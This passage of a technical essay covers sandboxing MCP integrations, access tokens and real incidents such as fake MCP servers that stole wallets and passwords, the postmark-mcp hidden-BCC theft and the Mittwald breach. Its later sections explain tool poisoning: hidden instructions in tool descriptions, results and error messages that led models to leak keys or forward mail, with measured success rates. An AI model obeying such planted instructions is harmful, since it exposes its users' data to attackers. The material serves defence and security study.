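Nooks had no such protection because x86 computers in 2003 generally lacked the hardware for it. Microsoft calls the technique DMA remapping, and heise online's *Microsoft wants to make Windows drivers more secure* lists it among the measures planned for drivers that stay in the kernel. WinFuture reports that Microsoft intends to enforce limits on devices' memory access from 2027. Microsoft also plans to improve user-mode drivers for PCI Express devices that use DMA, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Launches Windows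 Driver Quality Initiative to Reduce BSOD Crashes*.

If the Wi-Fi driver supplies a wrong address, an IOMMU blocks the resulting write before it damages the kernel. A malicious Wi-Fi driver would still handle every packet that passes through its buffers, and could read whatever the sender had not encrypted.

### What a malicious driver can still do

Swift and colleagues designed Nooks "for mistakes, not abuse". A malicious driver under Nooks still runs in kernel mode, so it can switch the processor to its own memory tables and then write anywhere. The 99 percent figure therefore applies only to bugs. User mode is a stronger barrier because the processor prevents user-mode processes from switching memory tables, but a malicious driver can still do a lot without that ability.

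Suppose Alice's keyboard has a UMDF driver, which receives each key press and reports it to Windows. If a bug crashes the driver, Windows restarts it and Alice has to retype a few words. Isolation and restarting are close to a complete remedy for this kind of fault.

If the driver is malicious, it can misuse the key presses in three ways without ever crashing:

- **Copying.** The driver sees every password and message Alice types, and it may be able to send them to an outside server.
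- **Withholding.** The driver can drop key presses, such as the shortcut Alice uses to lock her screen when she leaves her desk.
- **Falsifying.** The driver can report keys that Alice never pressed. Windows delivers them to whichever program is active, and that program normally runs with Alice's rights. The driver could delete a document in this way although its own account may not even open it.

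Falsified keys do the most damage, because they let the driver use rights it does not have. The kernel checks whether Alice's program may delete Alice's document, and allows the deletion because the program has permission. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority misleads it into using that authority.

A malicious camera driver can likewise copy pictures, withhold them or show an old recording as if it were live. It usually cannot delete a document this way, because a video program displays or stores pictures rather than treating them as commands. As with the temperature sensor, the harm depends on what the receiving program does with the false data.

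A malicious driver could also break out of user mode and take control of the kernel by exploiting a bug in the code that handles its calls to the kernel or its messages to the reflector. Chappell's observation about mistakes in Microsoft's own kernel code suggests that such bugs are a realistic concern, although many bugs, like CrowdStrike's, are of no use to an attacker. User mode still makes the attack considerably harder, because the attacker has to find a usable flaw and Microsoft can fix it with an update. A malicious kernel-mode driver has control of the machine as soon as Windows loads it.

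## Confining an integration's code on the user's computer

Premise 2, that the same kind of limit can confine an integration's code, holds for local integrations. Operating systems already provide the tools for confinement, and confinement slows the code only slightly. But many local integrations run without it because nobody has set it up.

### The rights of a local integration

A local integration already runs in user mode, so even without a sandbox it is unlikely to crash the whole machine as CrowdStrike's driver did.

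But *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) points out that many local integrations inherit all of the agent's operating system privileges. Alice's spreadsheet integration then has her rights, unlike a driver running under LocalService. It can open her documents, read the data her browser has stored, and change her personal Windows settings, for instance to make a program run again after she closes the agent.

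### The fake integrations that Apiiro found

On November 26, 2026, the security company Apiiro reported on two malicious integrations on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They posed as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster, and offered to check how many points a trader had earned towards token giveaways. As The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) explains, a user had to copy one from GitHub and connect it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) gives further details of what happened once the host application started it:

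1. The integration launched a hidden background task.
2. In Apiiro's test on Windows, this task began downloading an encrypted program about 18 seconds later.
3. A second, hidden process loaded the program into memory. The program collected data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, a password manager and chat applications, and sent it to the attackers.
4. Another program went into the user's application data folder, along with a change to the user's registry settings that made Windows run it. It watched the clipboard and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own.

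None of this required administrator rights, because an ordinary account can read those files, write to that folder and change those settings.

The attackers' 23 addresses had received about $49,900, with the first payments in February. This total is a poor measure of the damage from integrations, because only two of the operation's 36 repositories (published code projects) were MCP servers. The others included trading bots and wallet tools. Apiiro did not publish the number of victims.

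A repository's popularity on GitHub did not show that it was safe. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run, and 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had engaged with the repositories appeared to have been created in batches. Other attackers have used the same disguise. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of them disguised as AI skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026.

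### Approval prompts and limits on the process

Denying every tool call would not have protected Alice's passwords. Many host applications ask the user before they carry out a tool call, but they have to start a local integration before they can request its list of tools, so the malicious code was running before the model could propose a call. The code also opened files and connections by calling the kernel directly, much as a UMDF driver can call the kernel without involving the reflector.

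A well-aligned model could not have prevented the attack either, because the attack used no prompt injection and did not depend on the model's behavior. Asking the user for permission before the host application started the integration could have prevented it, but a user who had just chosen to install the integration would probably have agreed.

Limits on the integration's process would have worked better. A points checker needs to contact the exchange and little else, so its limits could have been tight:

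| Limit | What it would have prevented | What it would have left possible |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the user's home folder | Reading browser and wallet data, and installing the clipboard program in the user's folder | Changing the clipboard, which is not a file |
| Connections only to the exchange's addresses | Downloading the malicious program and sending out stolen data | Clipboard changes by a program already included in the copied code |
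| No new processes | Loading the malicious program in a second process | The same theft by code rewritten to run in the first process |

The limit on files matters most, because it puts the stolen data out of reach however the attackers write their code. The limit on connections would have stopped this attack at the download. But once the clipboard program is running, it doesn't need a connection, because it has the attackers' addresses built in and the victim sends the money. Forbidding new processes is the weakest of the three on its own, since the attackers could adapt to it fairly easily.

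### How a sandbox enforces the limits

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several mechanisms for confining MCP servers that run arbitrary code or use sensitive resources. They work at different points, so a sandbox usually combines them.

A **container** is a group of processes that the kernel gives a separate view of the file system, the network and other running programs. Inside a container, the spreadsheet integration would start without access to any of Alice's files. The host application can then mount a folder, making it available inside the container as read-only or writable. If the host application mounts only the folder with the spreadsheets, the integration has no path to the tax return.

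Everything in the mounted folder is still exposed to the integration. If the folder is writable, a malicious integration could put a macro (a small program inside a document) into a spreadsheet there, and the macro would run outside the container with Alice's rights if she opened the file and allowed it. Containers also share the machine's kernel, so a kernel bug may let code escape. A **virtual machine** reduces this risk by giving the integration its own kernel, but it usually takes more memory and starts more slowly.

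A **system-call filter** restricts what a process can ask the kernel to do. The sandbox gives the kernel a list of permitted calls before the integration's code starts, and the kernel refuses all others. This can prevent the integration from starting other programs, but some integrations need to do so. For instance, one that manages code may have to run the version-control program Git. Linux's standard filter, seccomp, cannot read the file name in a request to open a file, so it cannot let the integration open a spreadsheet while blocking a tax return. Other Linux mechanisms, such as AppArmor, can restrict access to particular files.

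A sandbox can restrict network access with **firewall rules** or a **proxy**. A firewall rule typically permits connections to certain numerical addresses. But large hosting networks serve many customers' sites from the same addresses, and the fake integrations downloaded their program through one of these networks, Cloudflare. A rule that permitted a legitimate site on Cloudflare might have permitted the download too. A proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox that relays the integration's connections, can check the site's name instead. Neither method can easily determine whether Alice wanted to send a particular piece of data to a permitted site.

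*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine, with quotas for processor time, memory and disk space. It also says that containers must not inherit the host's credentials or environment variables, because an integration that inherits them all may get keys meant for other programs.

### Measurements with AgentBound

Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound, which runs each MCP server in its own container without changing the server's code. A container starts with no permissions. The server comes with a file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files, and the user then approves specific folders, network addresses and environment variables.

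The first test used a server written to steal a private key for logging in to other computers. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With its file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

Bühler and colleagues then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight and partly stopped a ninth. It blocked a map server and a weather server that had secretly switched to an attacker's address, because the user had approved only the legitimate address. The five it did not stop included a server with a flaw that let attackers insert commands into its database queries. The sandbox had to allow the database connection because the server needed it to do its job. Another was a clock whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency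 transfers made through a different integration, so the clock's own code did not have to do anything forbidden.

Fourteen servers are too few to predict how often a sandbox would stop real attacks. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers wrote the permissions for ten of the servers by hand during testing and analysed each server's code themselves. A user who didn't know what was hidden in a server's code might approve more permissions. Still, the attacks that AgentBound stopped include the kind Apiiro found, in which an integration's code takes files or contacts addresses that its job does not require.

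The permissions need to be specific. Bühler and colleagues used a language model to list the permissions that 296 popular MCP servers need. About 83 percent needed outgoing network access and 74 percent needed to read files, so at least 57 percent needed both, which is the combination a thief needs. If Alice could only allow or forbid all file access and all network access, most of these servers would still have enough access to steal her documents.

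The sandbox cost little time:

| | MacBook Pro | Debian Linux virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time to start a server | 0.09 to 0.32 seconds | 0.18 to 0.43 seconds |
| Average extra time per operation, such as reading a file | 0.6 milliseconds | 0.29 milliseconds |

Isolation slows integrations much less than it slowed the busiest components in the Nooks experiments, because an agent calls tools far less often and spends much more time waiting for the model. The slowdown is therefore hardly a reason to leave an integration unconfined.

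AgentBound leaves a gap during installation because it downloads and installs the server's package inside the container before applying the network restrictions. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package with a name similar to that of an official GitHub integration. During installation, its code sent out details such as the computer's name and the current folder. Under AgentBound, such code could reach only what was inside the container, but it could send that data anywhere until the restrictions took effect. Installing packages in a separate container that holds none of the user's files would close most of this gap.

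### What Windows contains by default

In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a registry in Windows where agents can find integrations, which it calls agent connectors, and said Windows would confine these integrations by default. If an app comes in Microsoft's MSIX package format and includes the required information, Windows adds its integration to the registry when the user installs the app and removes it when the user uninstalls it. Users and administrators can control which integrations each agent may use, and Microsoft says they can log the messages between agents and integrations.

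A contained integration runs in a separate Windows session under a separate agent account. Microsoft lists what this means in practice:

| Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|
| The user's files, unless the user agrees | Certain user files, if the user agrees |
| The user's settings, registry and credentials | The agent account's own files and registry |
| The apps and windows the user is working with | The internet |
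| Running programs that change the user's session | Running programs in the agent's session |

This is close to what LocalService does for drivers. If Windows had confined the fake integrations, they could still have downloaded their malicious program and started new processes, but they would have found the agent account's files instead of Alice's. The clipboard program would probably have failed too, because Microsoft (2026) says separate sessions prevent an agent from accessing the user's clipboard.

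Containment would not have applied to the fake integrations. It requires the integration to be an .exe program with an MSIX package, and these were Python projects that users copied from GitHub and entered in their agent's own configuration. The host application therefore started them directly, without the registry. Integrations distributed as MCP bundles, a packaging format for MCP servers, cannot run contained either. Microsoft keeps these bundles out of the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors".

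So containment is the default for packaged integrations that agents reach through the registry, but not for local integrations in general. Microsoft describes the feature as a preview that may change substantially before commercial release.

With the agent account, permission to open files belongs to the host application, not to the individual integration. If Alice lets the spreadsheet integration open her documents, every other integration that the host application uses can open them too.

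### Sandboxing in coding agents

Developers who want tighter limits on Windows can use Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available in October 2026. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that software may use, and MXC enforces the list from outside the software, so the software cannot give itself more access. In an example from Microsoft's *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a coding agent can edit a website's code and read the server's configuration, but cannot change that configuration even if it decides that would be the quickest solution.

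MXC could have enforced both the file limit and the network limit on the fake integrations. But developers choose whether to put code that the model writes, plugins, tools or the entire agent into a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* similarly says that the agent runs in the user's session and that tool calls "can run inside containers". Administrators had less control at first, because policies for managing these containers through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, were due "soon" after the October release, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026).

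It therefore matters which part of a coding agent is in the sandbox. GitHub's Copilot CLI uses MXC to restrict code that the agent generates and runs, according to Microsoft. OpenAI has worked with Microsoft on a similar use for its coding agent, Codex. This kind of sandbox limits the damage if the agent runs a bad command, but it doesn't by itself cover a local integration, which the host application starts as a separate process.

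The alternative is to put the whole agent in a container. This also confines any integration the agent starts there, because new processes stay in the container. But the container has to hold everything the agent needs. For a coding agent, that might be a whole project's source code and the credentials for publishing it, and each integration could reach all of this. A separate container for each integration, as in AgentBound, avoids the problem.

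### Crashes, hangs and the wrong folder

Suppose the spreadsheet integration is not malicious but has bugs. If it crashes, a sandbox makes almost no difference, because the integration already runs in its own process. The host application detects that the connection has closed and can report the error to the model or restart the integration. A crash halfway through saving a file may damage the file with or without a sandbox.

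A sandbox also does not detect an integration that hangs, because waiting forever doesn't violate the sandbox's restrictions. The host application needs a timer to detect this, like the one the reflector uses for drivers. A memory quota helps if the integration is stuck in a loop that uses more and more memory, because the loop reaches the limit before it slows down the whole computer.

The sandbox matters much more when a bug destroys files. An integration might delete its temporary files after each task, and a mistake in a path could make it delete the parent folder too. If it runs under Alice's account, that folder might contain all her documents. In a container with one writable folder, it can delete only that folder's contents. If the integration only needs to read spreadsheets, a read-only mount prevents the deletion.

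Alice would still lose the spreadsheets in a writable folder. She would need a backup, or a host application that gives the integration copies and replaces the originals only after she has checked the results.

Some bugs do no harm until an outsider exploits them. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents are installing abandoned MCP servers because these servers appear in the models' training data. Serious flaws in the servers stay unpatched. An attacker who uses such a flaw to take over a sandboxed integration gets only the integration's permissions instead of all of Alice's, although the sandbox does not repair the flaw.

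## Harm done within the permissions an integration was given

A sandbox could have kept the fake points checkers away from Alice's passwords, because checking points doesn't require her passwords. An integration that sends Alice's mail is harder to confine. It has to receive the text of her messages and send them, and those two permissions are enough for a malicious integration to pass her messages to someone else. The boundary controls both permissions, as premise 3 requires, but it has to grant them for the integration to work.

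Least privilege removes the permissions that a task doesn't need. The remaining damage is the worst action that the granted permissions still allow. If P is the set of granted permissions and h(a) is the harm done by an action a, then

D(P) = the largest h(a) among all actions a that P allows.

Removing a permission can lower D or leave it unchanged. But D cannot fall below D(N), where N is the set of permissions the task requires, unless someone changes the task, for instance by giving its most dangerous step to another component.

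D is a realistic estimate for a malicious integration but usually too pessimistic for a bug, which is more likely to lose a message than to send it to the worst possible recipient.

### The hidden copies sent by postmark-mcp

Companies use the Postmark service to send emails such as invoices and password resets from their software. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an integration called postmark-mcp was sending its author a copy of every message. Koi described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

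The author had taken the code of Postmark's genuine integration from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. Postmark had no part in this and had never published its integration there. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line, which put the author's address in the BCC field of each message. (BCC, or blind carbon copy, sends someone a copy without showing their address to the other recipients.)

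Suppose a user of that version asked an agent to send an invoice to a customer:

1. The model called the integration's send tool with the customer's address, a subject and the text. If the host application showed these inputs to the user, they looked correct.
2. The integration added its author as a hidden recipient.
3. The integration passed the message to Postmark with the user's valid credentials.
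4. Postmark delivered the message to both addresses, and the integration reported success to the model.

The theft used only permissions that a mail integration needs. The integration didn't have to read the user's documents or contact an unfamiliar server, because Postmark delivered the copy. A container that allowed connections only to Postmark would not have stopped it. The integration added the extra recipient after the model made the tool call, so neither the user nor the model could have noticed it there. The extra recipient appeared in Postmark's mail logs, which both companies told users to check.

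Besides revealing private information, some of the copied messages could let anyone who reads them take over an account, for example by using a password-reset link before its intended recipient does.

Koi estimated that the author received 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day. It took 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and assumed that each of the resulting 300 organizations sent 10 to 50 messages a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and one organization may account for several of them. It also reports that the author uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17. The 15 harmless versions would then have come out within about two days, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's account of a tool that had become part of developers' daily work.

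The author deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it. Copies that users had already installed kept working, and kept sending.

### Narrower permissions for a mail integration

Someone setting up a mail integration could grant it less and less. Each step rules out some harm by a malicious author:

| Permissions granted | Harm they rule out | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alice's rights on her computer | None that her account makes possible | Theft of files and passwords, and all the harm in the rows below |
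| The mail service only | Reading her files, contacting other servers | Reading or deleting stored mail |
| Sending only | Reading or deleting stored mail | Hidden copies of outgoing mail, forged messages to anyone |
| Sending to approved recipients only | Hidden copies to the author, forged messages to strangers | Altered, misdirected or missing messages among the approved recipients |

The first two reductions are worthwhile, but only the list of approved recipients would have stopped the postmark-mcp attack. The mail service or a proxy would have had to enforce the list, because the integration cannot be trusted to check its own messages.

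A list of approved recipients works well for a weekly report that goes to the same five colleagues, but badly for password resets, which go to anyone with an account. The integration's author could become an approved recipient by opening an account with the company.

An integration with only a few permissions can still do serious harm. If it changes the bank account number on an invoice, the customer may pay the attacker, and one such payment could do more damage than weeks of copying mail.

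The same permissions limit bugs more effectively. A faulty integration might send an invoice to the wrong person or send it a hundred times. A list of approved recipients keeps the invoice from reaching strangers, and a cap on messages per hour stops the repetition early.

### Letting a trusted component send the message

In every row of the table, the integration holds the credentials for the mail service and decides what the final message contains. The user would be safer if a trusted component did both. Similarly, OpenSSH's monitor signs data for the unprivileged child without giving it the private key.

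For mail, the host application could include a small sending component that holds the token. The integration would prepare a draft in a container without network access and return it to this component, which would compare every recipient in the draft, including BCC recipients, with those in the model's call. It would reject any draft with an extra address and send the others itself. This check would have caught the unrequested recipient in the postmark-mcp case, and the integration would have had no other way to send the message.

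This changes the result because sending mail is no longer among the integration's permissions. The table's rows only narrow that permission.

Checking the text is harder. If the integration lays out invoices, the sender can't require the draft to match the model's input word for word. It can check that the amount and account number are unchanged, or show the finished message to the user. But someone who approves fifty messages a day will probably stop reading them closely.

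The sender also has to handle each mail service's format, and a bug in the sender would affect every integration that relies on it. For plain messages, it is simpler for the sender to take the recipient and text directly from the model's call, so that the user doesn't need a third-party integration.

### Access tokens

An integration's permissions on online accounts depend largely on access tokens. These are normally bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. A stolen token's scopes, lifetime and audience (the service it is meant for) affect what a thief can do with it. Other services should reject it.

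Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a host application gets a token for a remote integration:

1. The host application sends a request without a token. The integration refuses it and should name the scope it needs, such as files:read.
2. The host application opens a browser, where the user logs in and agrees to the access. The host application's request names the integration that the token is for.
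3. The authorization server issues an access token, which the host application then sends with every request.
4. If a later call needs another scope, such as files:write, the integration refuses again, and the host application should ask for a token that covers it.

In the last step, the specification recommends requesting the old scopes along with the new one, so that the user doesn't lose permissions that other tasks need. The drawback is that scopes accumulate. An agent that once had to edit a file may keep permission to edit long after it only needs to read.

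The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the host application can exchange for new access tokens without another login. The host application can then keep its access for months even if each access token lasts only an hour.

An integration that connects to another company's service holds a second token, which that company's authorization server issued. This token never reaches the user's computer, so a sandbox there cannot protect it.

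### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German web host, offered its customers an MCP server through which AI assistants could manage their websites. In autumn 2026, an attacker used a flaw in that server to break into 56 customer projects. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarizes the timeline that the company's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on November 7:

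| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 21 | The attacker first tests the flaw |
| From October 23 | The attacker registers test accounts and behaves much like an ordinary customer |
| October 27 | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| November 4 | Mittwald notices unusual behavior, traces it to the MCP server and switches the server off |
| November 5 | Mittwald blocks affected projects and disables logins to its control panel, mStudio |
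| November 6 | Mittwald finishes examining the 56 projects and finds no others |

The attacker read session tokens, which mStudio uses to recognize customers who have already logged in. A stolen token works without the customer's password or second login factor. It gave its holder all of the customer's rights in every project the customer could access. Only customers who had used the MCP server were affected.

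The integration was faulty rather than malicious, and customers could have done little about the fault because the vulnerable code ran on Mittwald's machines. Even if a customer had run an AI assistant in a well-configured container with no file access, the attacker would still have obtained the token. According to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026), it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries.

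Narrower tokens would have helped. If a web agency manages 30 projects and connects an assistant to work on one, a token limited to that project exposes only that project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, recommends checking whether a provider lets users limit tokens, for example to single projects or to read-only access.

Mittwald revoked all the tokens. It also told affected customers to look for SSH keys and users they had not created, and to replace any passwords stored in their projects for databases, mail accounts and other services. An attacker who had used a token to add an SSH key could still log in to the server directly after the token was revoked.

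Other providers hold similar collections of credentials. GitBook, which hosts technical documentation, keeps access to its customers' accounts on code-hosting sites to synchronize their documents. Cornelißen (2026), in *GitBook-Angriff mit KI-Agenten*, reports that an attacker obtained some of GitBook's infrastructure credentials on November 2, and that customers' tokens may have leaked. GitBook had not explained how the attacker got in, so there is no evidence that its MCP server was involved. GitGuardian warns of the same concentration of risk at Smithery, a registry that hosts many MCP servers for users who would otherwise run them themselves.

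A fault can expose data without an attacker. According to AuthZed, in June 2025 Asana, a project management software company, found a bug in its MCP server that could show one customer's projects and tasks to another. This could have happened even if both customers were using valid tokens with sensible scopes.

### How much a stolen token exposes

A rough calculation shows how scope and lifetime contribute. Suppose a thief steals a token that allows reading mail. The number of exposed messages is

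E = S + r × T,

where S is the number of stored messages within the token's scope, r is the number of new ones per day, and T is the number of days before the token expires or someone revokes it.

Say that Alice's mailbox holds 40,000 messages and gets 50 more each day, and that her invoices folder holds 200 and gets 2 more each day. If the mail service can limit a token to one folder, the results are:

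| Scope | Token works for 90 days | Token works for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mailbox | 44,500 messages | About 40,002 messages |
| Invoices folder | 380 messages | About 200 messages |

Narrowing the scope alone reduces the exposure by 99 percent, while shortening the lifetime alone reduces it by only 10 percent, because the old messages are available from the first minute.

The calculation assumes that the thief can copy 40,000 messages in an hour, or about 11 a second. If the mail service allowed only 1,000 an hour, the short-lived token for the whole mailbox would expose 1,000 messages, while the 90-day token would still expose all 44,500. A short lifetime is therefore much more useful when combined with a limit on speed. Meyer said that "only seconds passed" between some of the attacker's steps at Mittwald, which suggests that an hour would have been enough to do considerable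 damage.

A stolen credential's lifetime matters more for sending messages than for reading them, because even a short-lived credential can let a thief read old messages. With a cap of 20 messages an hour, a thief could send 20 forged messages using a credential that lasts one hour and 43,200 using one that lasts 90 days.

These figures apply to a thief who has one token and cannot get another. A malicious integration gets a new token whenever the host application renews the old one, so expiry does not stop the integration while the user keeps using it. The Mittwald attacker might also have read new tokens as long as the flaw remained open and customers kept connecting.

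### MCP's token rules since July 2026

The MCP revision of July 28, 2026 sets out rules for tokens in *Authorization* and in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Some are requirements and others are recommendations:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| The host application names the intended integration when it requests a token | Required |
| The integration accepts only tokens issued for it | Required |
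| The integration does not pass the host application's token on to another service | Required |
| Host applications and integrations store tokens securely | Required |
| Authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Host applications request only the scopes they need | Recommended |
| Remote integrations follow these authorization rules at all | Recommended |

Most of this is not new. The June 2025 version already required host applications to name the intended integration, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes the 2026 changes as refinements of established methods.

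The specification's rules are strictest about a token's audience, meaning the service it was issued for. Suppose a malicious weather integration receives a token from Alice's host application and presents it to her document integration. If the document integration checks the audience, it rejects the token. This check confines a stolen token to one service, but it doesn't prevent misuse at that service, which is the kind of misuse that occurred with postmark-mcp. Narrower scopes and shorter lifetimes would limit such misuse, but the specification only recommends them.

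The rules also cover only integrations that the host application reaches over the web. A local integration often has a fixed key in its environment instead. What that key permits and how long it lasts depend on the service that issued it.

Software does not always follow even the strict rules. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the official TypeScript development kit, which many developers use to build integrations, did not check a token's audience until an update in October 2026. An integration built with the kit could accept a valid token meant for a different service. The new check is off by default, and developers have to change their code in two places to turn it on.

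The same update fixed a flaw that could send one user's results to another. The kit matches each answer to a request by number, and every host application numbers its requests from zero. If an integration handled all its users through one shared connection object, two users' requests could have the same number, and the kit could send an answer to the wrong user. The kit's published examples had used this arrangement.

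Requests no longer belong to a session, so an integration also has to check each one separately. Data that used to belong to a session can now be passed as a handle, a piece of text that refers to stored information. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who reads a handle may be able to use it like a credential. An integration can prevent this by checking that the handle belongs to the user whose token came with the request.

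### Confused deputies

The developer of postmark-mcp deliberately misused the integration's permissions. A non-malicious integration can do similar harm as a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into misusing its own permissions. One example is the program that deletes Alice's document when a malicious keyboard driver reports false key presses.

Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the computer's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

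An integration can stay within its own permissions and still give a user data that the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a company's document integration holds one token that opens every employee's files, and its code checks which files each employee may open. If that code has a bug, an employee named Bob can get the salary list without permission, because the document service receives only the integration's token. Using Bob's own token for his requests avoids the problem, since the service then checks his rights.

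A UMDF driver can impersonate an application, which lets it use the application's rights for a single callback, but only if both the installation file and the application allow it. By contrast, a user typically approves an integration's token once, and the integration may then use it for months, for requests unrelated to the one the user had in mind.

The MCP specification addresses another version of the problem, which arises when an integration connects many host applications to one outside service and identifies itself to that service the same way each time. If the service has a record of Alice's earlier consent, it may not ask her again. An attacker could register their own host application with the integration and use that consent to get a token. The specification therefore requires the integration to ask for her consent separately for each newly registered host application.

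The host application can be a confused deputy too. It holds the tokens for all of Alice's integrations, and text from one may mislead the model into using another.

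## What an integration tells the model

Suppose Alice connects two integrations to the same agent. One looks up the weather. It runs in a container without access to her files and can contact only its own weather service. The other handles her mail and holds a token for reading and sending messages. The model reads the text that the weather integration supplies, and it can also use the mail integration. A malicious weather integration may therefore be able to do more than its own permissions seem to allow.

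Premise 3 is that an integration can do harm only through permissions the boundary controls. A container controls access to files and connections, but not how a sentence in a weather report affects what the model does next.

### Descriptions, results and error messages

An integration's text reaches the model by three routes. One is through tool descriptions, which arrive as soon as the host application connects and stay in the context even if the model never uses the tools. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a malicious description can therefore influence the model before the user has any tool call to approve.

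Other parts of a tool's definition can also carry hidden instructions. In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025) hid instructions in four of them and connected the tool to Cursor, a coding agent. Cursor rejected one definition because it contained an invalid data type. In another test, the model tried to follow the instructions, but Cursor rejected the resulting call. The other two attacks succeeded, and someone who reviewed only the tool's description would have missed both. One used a non-standard extra field, and the other used only the name of an input.

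Tool results arrive after each call, so the user cannot review them in advance. A malicious integration can return harmless text for months before it returns something harmful.

When a call returns an error, such as an invalid date, MCP recommends that the host application pass it to the model so that the model can correct the call. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes such an error as something "the model reads and recovers from". A malicious error message can exploit this because the model uses the message to work out what to do differently.

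Kosman demonstrated the problem with a weather tool whose code and description were both harmless. The weather service behind the tool answered an ordinary request with an error message in which it asked for the contents of a private key file. The model read the file through a different integration and repeated the request with the key included. The service then returned the temperature as it normally would.

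### From the weather integration to Alice's mail

Say Alice asks for tomorrow's forecast. The malicious weather integration returns one, along with an instruction to forward her latest messages to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, every step is within somebody's permissions:

1. The weather integration returns text, which is its job.
2. The model generates a call to read recent messages. The host application carries it out, because Alice connected the mail integration for this purpose.
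3. The mail integration presents Alice's token. The mail service finds the token valid and returns the messages.
4. The model generates a call to send them on, and the mail service delivers them.

The weather integration did not open a file or contact an unfamiliar server, so its container had nothing to block. If the host application asks Alice to approve each call, she could still stop the theft at step 2 or 4, provided she sees and reads the full inputs.

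A list of approved mail recipients would also prevent step 4. But the malicious text could instead lead the model to put the messages into the location field of its next weather request, much as Kosman's model put the key into a retry. The messages would then leave through the one connection the weather integration is allowed to make. The host application could prevent this by accepting only locations from a fixed list of cities.

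Here the model is the confused deputy. The weather integration has no authority over Alice's mail, but the model can use that authority through the host application. Willison considers language models "extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks" because they trust convincing text whatever its source. The compiler in Hardy's story could have checked whether the user had the right to change the billing file. The model receives Alice's request and the weather report in the same context and has no reliable way to tell which sentences carry her authority.

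Most drivers have no comparable channel. The malicious keyboard driver is an exception, because its false key presses act with the rights of whichever program is active. Similarly, an integration that returns text can influence how the model uses every other tool in the session. Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore describes risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server".

### Tests of poisoned tool descriptions

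Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for attacks through tool descriptions and demonstrated them on Cursor. In one experiment, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions to read private files and pass them along as an extra input, and the model followed them. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input.

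The company's other experiment closely resembles the weather-and-mail case. The company connected Cursor to a trusted mail integration and a malicious one that offered only addition. The malicious integration's description contained a claim that, for technical reasons, all mail had to go to a certain address. The agent never called the addition tool, but it sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

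These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it worked. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) measured its success rate with 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Each case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool description. An attack counted as successful if the model generated a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's instruction. The poisoned tool never ran, so sandboxing it would have made no difference.

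Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5 percent, and the highest was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in under 3 percent of cases, and most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction. The rates also depended on the type of attack:

- Altering an input of a call that the user wanted, such as a mail's recipient, worked in 46.7 percent of cases.
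- Using a request for the poisoned tool's own function to trigger a different, harmful call worked in 36.7 percent.
- Adding a harmful call whenever the user asked for some related action worked in 26.7 percent.

So the kind of attack that would redirect Alice's mail was the most successful. Greater ability did not protect the models either. Qwen3-8b, a small open model, followed 14.0 percent of the attacks with reasoning off and 41.8 percent with it on.

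A more recent test found much lower rates for some newer models. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 on 45 attack scenarios, most of which used descriptions. They ran each combination in 11 frameworks (libraries for building host applications) and in one setup without a framework. The tests used a harmless server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned tools, and a secret file planted for the agent to leak.

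| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
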